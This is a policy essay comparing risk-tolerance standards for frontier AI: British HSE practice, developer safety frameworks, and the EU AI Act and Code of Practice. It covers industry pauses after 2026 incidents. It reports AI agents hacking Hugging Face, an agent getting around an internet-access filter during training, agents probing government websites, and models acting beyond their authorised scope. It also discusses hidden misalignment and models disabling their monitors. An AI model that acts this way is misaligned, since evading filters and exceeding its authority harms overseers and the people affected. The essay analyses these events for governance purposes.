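Suppose the company in the release example has adopted every safeguard that the test requires, and the probability of the 10,000-death event is still one in a thousand a year. The only remaining measure is to withdraw the model, which would cost £5 billion. The spending limit is £200 million, so the company may keep the model available.

HSE would consider that risk intolerable at a factory. Its guideline limit for a single accident killing 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. The disaster the model could cause is five times as likely and would kill 200 times as many people, yet the company has met its duty to do what is reasonably practicable. That duty therefore needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk.

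HSE's better-known limits are on the risk to each individual, so they would miss a catastrophic risk spread across many people. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, spread across 8 billion people, gives each person about a 1 in 800 million chance of dying in a year, far below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk would even allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction.

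Catastrophes therefore need a limit on the risk from the whole event, which HSE calls societal risk. HSE believes that society minds one accident killing ten people more than ten accidents killing one person each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. But HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites recorded a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk, and of asking operators to take the cheaper measures voluntarily. A regulator that copied this policy for AI would have the least power over catastrophes, which worry people most.

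The upper limits in British guidance are numbers, and it is fair to ask whether words could do the same job. A verbal limit could describe a probability, for example by forbidding a model unless nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe within 50 years. At one in a thousand a year, the chance over 50 years is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Many people would honestly say that they don't expect something with a 5% chance of happening, and they would say the same of something with a yearly risk of one in a million. So the limit would not settle the original dispute, and using the word "intolerable" would not settle it either.

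A limit based on something a reviewer can check is more promising. One example is the rule in American aviation law that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A similar rule for AI might forbid a company from offering a model that can guide a novice to a working pathogen if the failure of any one safeguard would give an attacker that guidance. Another rule might forbid further training of a model that can switch off the systems monitoring it. Reviewers could investigate compliance with both rules without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

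Rules like these can still block a harmless model or allow one that is dangerous in a way nobody listed. They also don't add up risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that, in their frameworks, developers mostly decide whether to accept each risk separately and often don't specify how much total risk is acceptable. A company could therefore stay just within each of six limits while its combined risk is higher than anyone would have approved.

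A standard can therefore set an upper limit on risk in words, by listing the conditions under which a developer must stop. But the people writing the list need at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide which conditions to include.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Shavell's analysis distinguishes between victims who are customers and victims who are strangers. A diner who knows that restaurants sometimes cause food poisoning can consider the risk before buying a meal, but a pedestrian has no dealings with the taxi company whose cab might hit him. Weil applies the same distinction to AI, noting that users who suffer harm can move to a competitor, while third parties have no such leverage. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would be strangers to the company whose model helped to cause it, and many would live in countries with no influence over its regulator.

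The reasonably practicable standard deals with part of this. HSE counts harm to the public as well as to workers, and values each death the same. Its upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who are paid for taking the risk. Strangers' lives therefore count in full, but strangers take no part in the decision. Feakins and colleagues think that affected stakeholders need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and give regulators, users and developers as examples. Those examples don't include members of the public who have never used a chatbot, though a pandemic could kill them too.

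Asking everyone for consent would be impractical. Nobody obtains the consent of each person who lives under a flight path, and most people accept that elected governments can set the limits. This argument justifies limits set by a public authority, but not limits that a company sets for itself. It is also weaker across borders, because a British or American regulator answers to its own government and not to the people exposed elsewhere.

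A developer might instead appeal to "globally at least equivalent", a principle that Ziosi and colleagues describe, under which a risk may be acceptable if the company has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It could argue, for example, that its model speeds up vaccine research enough to offset the pandemic risk it creates. Even if that were true, the people saved might not be the people endangered. Money can't fully solve this problem either, since it can't compensate someone who has died.

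### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that frontier developers proceed as though they knew the risk was low, without showing how they know it. The essay was written for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, though the views in the series are the writers' own. It examines documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have since revised theirs, so some complaints about particular clauses are out of date, but the main argument doesn't depend on those clauses.

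They compare developing frontier AI to walking through a minefield, where you need to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones you can't yet detect. In their view, the frameworks mostly address dangers that can already be detected. A company lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for them and prepares safeguards. If it then goes ahead, it is assuming that the total risk from dangers missing from the list is very small. None of the five companies justified that assumption.

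The essay gives persuasion as an example. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the capability well enough. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how Anthropic could make that case about a danger it had just described as poorly understood.

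The promise also covered overlooked threats one at a time. Fifty overlooked threats, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, would together create a risk of about 1 in 200, although none of them looks substantial alone. (The figures are invented.)

Collman and colleagues also object to how heavily companies rely on tests. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because better prompts may bring the ability out later or the model may be hiding it. Collman and colleagues quote sentences from the frameworks and insert the qualifications that the companies left out. For example, they add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that a set of protections was appropriate for its current models.

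They want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests might miss a danger, and how much residual risk it will accept. They accept that some of these figures would be guesses, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes the developer hasn't anticipated. Such guesses would still be useful, because a 20% chance calls for a different decision from a 0.2% chance. They expect that honest estimates would make continued development look reckless, and suspect that this is partly why companies don't publish any.

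The essay overstates the contrast with established industries, since even American aviation regulators leave crew errors and sabotage out of their calculations. But the older industries have learned from decades of accidents much of what they had overlooked, and AI developers have no comparable record.

The criticism applies to the reasonably practicable standard as well as to the companies. HSE looks only for reasonably foreseeable hazards, so a developer could comply by reducing every danger on its list, even if it ignored dangers that weren't listed. A regulator could narrow this gap by treating unexpected behaviour as foreseeable in general, even when nobody can predict its form. It could then ask about precautions that work against many dangers, such as releasing a model to a few users first or keeping the ability to withdraw it. HSE already says that whether to consider an unlikely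 event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

### What a defender of proceeding could answer

A defender could start by doubting the numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, and readers may trust a guess of 5% more simply because it appears in an official document. That is a good reason to publish a range and the reasoning behind it, but not to withhold estimates altogether. If the two groups of experts in the release example gave no numbers, they could argue for months about whether the safeguard was "proportionate" and never discover that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

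The lack of any catastrophe caused by a frontier model so far is weaker evidence for the defender than it may seem. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in ten each year, five years would still pass without one 59% of the time.

The forgone benefits are a much better argument. Suppose that releasing a model a year earlier would save 1,000 lives through faster medical research. This figure is invented too, but the order of magnitude isn't absurd for a technology that could speed up work on common diseases. If the only danger is an event that would kill 10,000 people, the release is expected to save more lives than it takes unless the probability of that event is above one in ten. Even the outside experts in the release example put that probability at only one in a thousand.

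The same benefit of 1,000 lives justifies only a very small risk of extinction, because the expected loss exceeds that if the probability is above about 1 in 8 million. A defender who takes extinction seriously therefore has to claim either that extinction is extraordinarily unlikely or that the benefits are vastly larger than 1,000 lives. Collman and colleagues say a developer should halt if the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits, and they think it does.

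British practice would make this defence harder to use. HSE lets a company count only the costs it bears itself, so a developer could count its lost profits but not the patients who died waiting for a treatment. The rule makes sense for a machine guard, because fitting one rarely deprives the public of anything important. But delaying a model might prevent it from saving lives, so a standard for frontier AI should let the regulator consider such losses. The regulator would have to keep these losses separate from the developer's lost profits, or the developer could count the same benefit twice.

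The argument also applies only to measures that would sacrifice the benefits, such as withholding the model. If the £10 million safeguard doesn't block legitimate work, a medical researcher can use the model just as well after the company adds it, so the benefit to patients is no reason to leave it out.

Defenders can add that a rival would build the model anyway, or that studying frontier models makes later ones safer. Collman and colleagues agree that Anthropic's research has improved people's understanding of AI. They object that Anthropic has not, to their knowledge, published an estimate of the risk it creates to compare with the risk it removes. Defenders who claim that the benefits outweigh the risk need some estimate of both, so they have little ground for refusing to give one.

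## What developers' own frameworks commit them to

The leading developers have published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and each has a phrase for when a risk is low enough. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's phrase comes from its announcement of the framework.

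| Developer and version | When the risk is low enough | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required in some cases, but with no veto |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Optional |
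| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Risks have been "reduced to manageable levels" | An internal governance body | Optional |
| Meta, February 2025 | The residual risk is "moderate" | Senior leaders | Optional |

Each developer can also rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, and the company publishes a log of what changed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

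None of these phrases works like Britain's "reasonably practicable" test. A company that has reduced a risk to a "moderate" or "manageable" level can stop there, even if another cheap safeguard would reduce it further. OpenAI's "minimize" sounds closer to that test, but because the company only has to minimize risk "sufficiently", it can decide when it has done enough.

A numerical standard would not necessarily be stricter. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test before it could be released. This limit is easy to check, but it measures how often a filter fails, not how likely a catastrophe is. Like the 99% filter in the biological weapons example, it would do little on its own to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

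### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a much plainer limit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not define acceptable risk with a number, but it clearly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise, and the company has revised the policy four times since. For each dangerous capability, the current version lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding set on its own.

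The industry-wide standard is for a developer to "make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously for models that could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It promises less for the most powerful models, those that could automate AI research. For these, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk and cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

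Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and it cannot match their precautions.

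Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not every competitor would have a strong argument. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and it added a reminder of this in April. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

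Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and it offers no way to decide who should stop first.

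Critics have mostly objected to the loss of the almost unconditional promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic could have made its original pledge conditional on competitors' behaviour if that was what it meant. A footnote in version 2.2 did already allow Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the basis of the policy.

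The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, takes a more favourable view. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This honesty helps outsiders see that they shouldn't rely on Anthropic to stop. It also confirms that the earlier limit lasted only until the company expected it to become burdensome.

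### Who checks Anthropic's judgement

In place of the old limit, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It is much like the document Ryan Greenblatt proposed, except that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and then send it to the board and the Trust.

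An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so they may publish their objections after the company has acted.

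A reviewer of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has to assess the claims in its section headings. One is that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

If a reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, the chance of a hidden problem that the company fails to contain is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If the reader takes them to mean 10% and 50%, the chance is 5%, more than ten times as high. Both readings are defensible, so two reviewers could accept the same wording and still disagree about whether to proceed.

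### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Developers can also struggle to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words, a step that comes before judging the safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

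Under the current, more precise definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities are improving at double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, automation must plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

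"Double" here means two years of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 9 × 9 = 81. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so the company has to estimate it.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July revision made clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Wording that nobody can apply does need fixing, but Anthropic changed the threshold while approaching it.

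In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold still required judgement, even though its definition included a number.

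Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and still did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Acting on a forecast is reasonable, since a company that waits for proof of acceleration will get it too late. But the promises about delay and outside review depend on a "highly capable" model, so it is unclear how many the announcement triggered. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

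Outsiders cannot easily check the forecast. METR had extensive access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public still has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

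### Judging risk by what competitors do

If a competitor already sells a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company can argue that the marginal risk of its own model is small.

Meta's 2025 thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that another product already creates may not count. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because society would gain much less from them if only one company adopted them.

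OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to lower its own safeguard requirements if it can confirm that a competitor has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the competitor's level, but OpenAI could satisfy it by being slightly better than the worst company in the market.

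Anthropic has no equivalent list of conditions for relaxing a safeguard, but it requires extra explanation when it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead in a high-risk industry. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a useful check because two people would otherwise make the decision alone.

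Marginal-risk arguments are most convincing for misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may use another. They are much weaker when the risk is that a developer loses control of its own model. A competitor's unreliable model doesn't make the developer's own model safer, and if both might escape, the total risk is roughly twice that of one.

Even for misuse, the argument can excuse every company at once. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models without adequate filters, and the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000 if any of the models is available but 1 in 10,000 if none is. If one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay the same because attackers would use the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it adds no risk, although together they make an attack ten times as likely.

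The total can also rise over time, as Alaga and Chen (2025) warn. In another invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000, and five developers each release four models a year. Each promises that a release will raise the existing risk by no more than 10%. If they all use their full allowance, the risk grows as follows:

| Time | Releases so far | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
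|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After one release | 1 | 1 in 9,091 |
| After one year | 20 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| After two years | 40 | About 1 in 220 |

After 40 releases that each raise the risk by 10%, the risk is about 45 times as high (1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45), because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. No developer has broken a promise. If the developers had measured the total against the risk at the start and shared a single 10% allowance, the yearly chance would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 9,091.

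### The comparison that European railways make

The European rail principle that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as existing ones resembles a marginal-risk clause but has a stricter baseline. The European Union's 2013 regulation on rail risk assessment requires a company that relies on such a comparison to choose a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two systems must also have similar functions and operate in similar conditions.

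A competitor's AI model would rarely qualify as a reference under those rules. It may be only a few months old, and its release doesn't show that anyone besides the company selling it found the risk acceptable. Similarly, a metro operator can't justify poor brakes by pointing to another city's trains if those trains would fail inspection.

The rail principle requires every new system to be at least as safe as the last, so the permitted risk per system can only stay level or fall, whereas in the 10% example it keeps rising. The word "globally" does allow some trade-offs, so a line could have slightly riskier doors if better signalling more than made up for them.

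The rail principle still doesn't limit total risk. Two equally safe metro lines will kill about twice as many people as one if they carry twice as many passengers. Railways can tolerate this because accidents are limited in scale and the second line brings its own benefits. A regulator that applied the principle to AI would also need a limit on the combined risk from all developers and an accepted reference system to start from, and no frontier model has yet been accepted as one.

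### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of what companies had promised. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighting some more heavily than others. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

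The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 developers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the developers could have improved greatly by borrowing from each other.

Developers had the least good practice to borrow in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Adopting the best available practice there would have earned a developer only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues found that the thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

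Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had identified before, which supports Collman and colleagues' complaint about the frameworks. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision. An outsider can't use such phrases to predict what the company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

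The low scores may partly reflect the study's criteria, which come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The criteria treat a proper risk tolerance as a stated probability and severity of harm, so a framework built on the reasonably practicable test would lose marks for leaving these out, however demanding it was. But this can't explain all of the low scores, because the study also accepted measurable conditions stated in words, and most companies didn't supply those either.

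The study assessed what companies had written, so its scores don't measure how careful they were in practice. Several frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's 34% was for a version that still included the pledge to pause but didn't have Risk Reports or the current rules on outside review. Its new policy would probably score higher on governance and lower on commitments to stop.

### What stopped work in 2026

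Developers stopped work several times in 2026, at considerable cost, but these decisions are mixed evidence that a framework's wording can constrain a company. Good evidence would be a company stopping because it failed to meet a criterion it had published in advance.

OpenAI's pauses began after the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the cyberattack threshold for "Critical", the highest capability level in its framework. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met strengthened controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

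The framework probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop only the work that fell short of the new controls, since it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But the break-in came first, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same judgement that month without the break-in. The framework's wording affected how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did. OpenAI confirmed the Critical label on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

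The next pause was clearly a response to agents' behavior, though news reports differ on which incident prompted it. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Outside pressure was also growing, since a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, not to escapes of this kind, and the company published its guidelines for pausing unsafe training runs only after this pause had begun.

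OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that the company applies a criterion. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore acted on test results before the public version had harmed anyone. However, its 2025 framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its authority before the company must withhold it, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard or OpenAI had become less tolerant after a summer of incidents. If OpenAI had become less tolerant, it might have released the same model after fewer incidents.

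Anthropic's summer pause was similar to OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic's policy allowed the pause but didn't require it, so the incidents explain it better than the policy does.

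Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

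Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and it did both in the month when it first had public shareholders to satisfy. A company that did not mean its safety language would have had little reason to make these sacrifices.

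It is less clear that the published policy was responsible. Anthropic had announced earlier that month that it had met its research threshold, but its promise to delay applies only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors are careful. Amodei said instead that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. The company was also under outside pressure. A researcher had resigned in September with a public warning about its safety practices, and Amodei had responded with an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

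WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that, at Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. The promise is stricter than anything in the company's written policy because it makes no exception for competitors. But Amodei made it in a speech, and the policy still lets Anthropic proceed when a competitor does.

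## What European and British law requires

Anthropic can change its own safety policy, but it must follow the law wherever it sells its models. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the companies that offer the most capable models on the European market. They must test these models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

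According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under its rules on systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who drafted the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow those rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

Article 55 doesn't specify how far a company must reduce the risk. It sets no number, has no equivalent of "reasonably practicable", and doesn't use the word "acceptable". That word comes from the Code, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according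 to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025.

### What a signatory has to write down

Under Commitment 1 of the Code, a company adopts a "state-of-the-art" safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models are acceptable. The framework has to describe and justify the company's acceptance criteria and outline the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

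Commitment 4 covers the decision to proceed. For each systemic risk, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers, which are capability thresholds under another name. The tiers must:

- describe what a model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as a risk estimate
- be measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached

A company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, unless it is one of the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

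The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that they are. Requiring companies to consider overall risk improves on their own frameworks, which mostly deal with one risk at a time.

When the company compares a model with its criteria, it has to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that people get around. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and its size can decide the result. In the made-up laboratory trial described earlier, a model raised novices' success rate by 6 percentage points, but the true increase could plausibly have been as high as 16. Suppose the company's next tier starts at 10 points. If it adds a margin of 3 points, the model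 counts as 9 and stays below the tier. If it uses the top of the plausible range, the model counts as 16 and needs the safeguards for that tier.

Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risks until they are acceptable, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market.

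Measure 4.2 is firmer than Anthropic's current policy because it has no exception for a company whose competitors are going ahead. A company could try to include one in its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify the exception to the AI Office. The Code's one allowance for other companies' models is that a company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

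Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life that are "sufficiently robust" against people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, and giving access to vetted users first. Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code doesn't require further safeguards once the risk is acceptable, whereas the British test still requires cheap ones.

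### How the Code fills in "acceptable"

The glossary doesn't define "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria companies use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, which is circular. Three of the principles in the Code's introductory recitals give some guidance.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. This is more demanding than the British idea of good practice. But even the best available test may not reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities.

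Under the principle of proportionality, the depth of a company's assessment and the detail of its reports depend on the size of the risk. A company could also argue that a safeguard costs too much, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and the Code defines "appropriate" measures as "suitable and necessary". But a necessary safeguard can be very expensive, and the Code has no counterpart to gross disproportion for deciding whether the company may reject it.

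The Code also refers to the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. The only stated consequence is that companies should take account of current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Inconclusive evidence doesn't by itself make a risk unacceptable under the Code.

A signatory to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words, such as the Code's examples "moderate" and "unlikely". These terms leave the same room for disagreement as the wording of Anthropic's Risk Report.

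The most useful requirement may be the Model Report that a company prepares before it puts a model on the market. The report is in effect a safety case, since it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and identify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Unlike a new medicine, however, the model can be released without the regulator's approval. The company normally submits the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and sometimes up to 15 business days later.

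A company may also do less work on a new model if it is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that passed the company's own assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. European rail law is stricter, because its reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use.

### The wording for high-risk systems

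The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run an electricity network. Article 9 requires their providers to manage risk so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. Providers must also use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible".

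Read literally, this means a provider can't stop at an acceptable level of risk if a better design would reduce it further, whatever that design costs. "Technically feasible" is close to "physically possible", the standard Lord Justice Asquith contrasted with "reasonably practicable" in the mining case.

European medical device rules offer some support for the literal reading. They used to require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the 2012 European edition of the industry's risk management standard warned that this phrase, unlike ALARP, left no room for economic considerations.

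There are also good arguments that Article 9 allows providers to consider cost. It covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Some limit also seems unavoidable in practice, since engineers can nearly always improve a design slightly with another year of work. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) similarly criticised the Commission's original draft, calling its requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness.

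The legislators adopted the Parliament's "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably", which the Parliament had wanted before "judged to be acceptable". Each side of the debate can therefore find support in the text.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

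As the law is written, the provider of a recruitment tool will therefore face a stricter duty to reduce risk than the provider of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. This is partly because Article 9 relates each risk to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. That explains why the legislators used a different method for frontier models, but not why they left out any duty to keep reducing the risk.

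### What the Commission can enforce

According to the Code of Practice, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the text). The Commission could therefore agree that a company kept to its framework and still find that it broke Article 55, for example because the framework's tiers were too lax.

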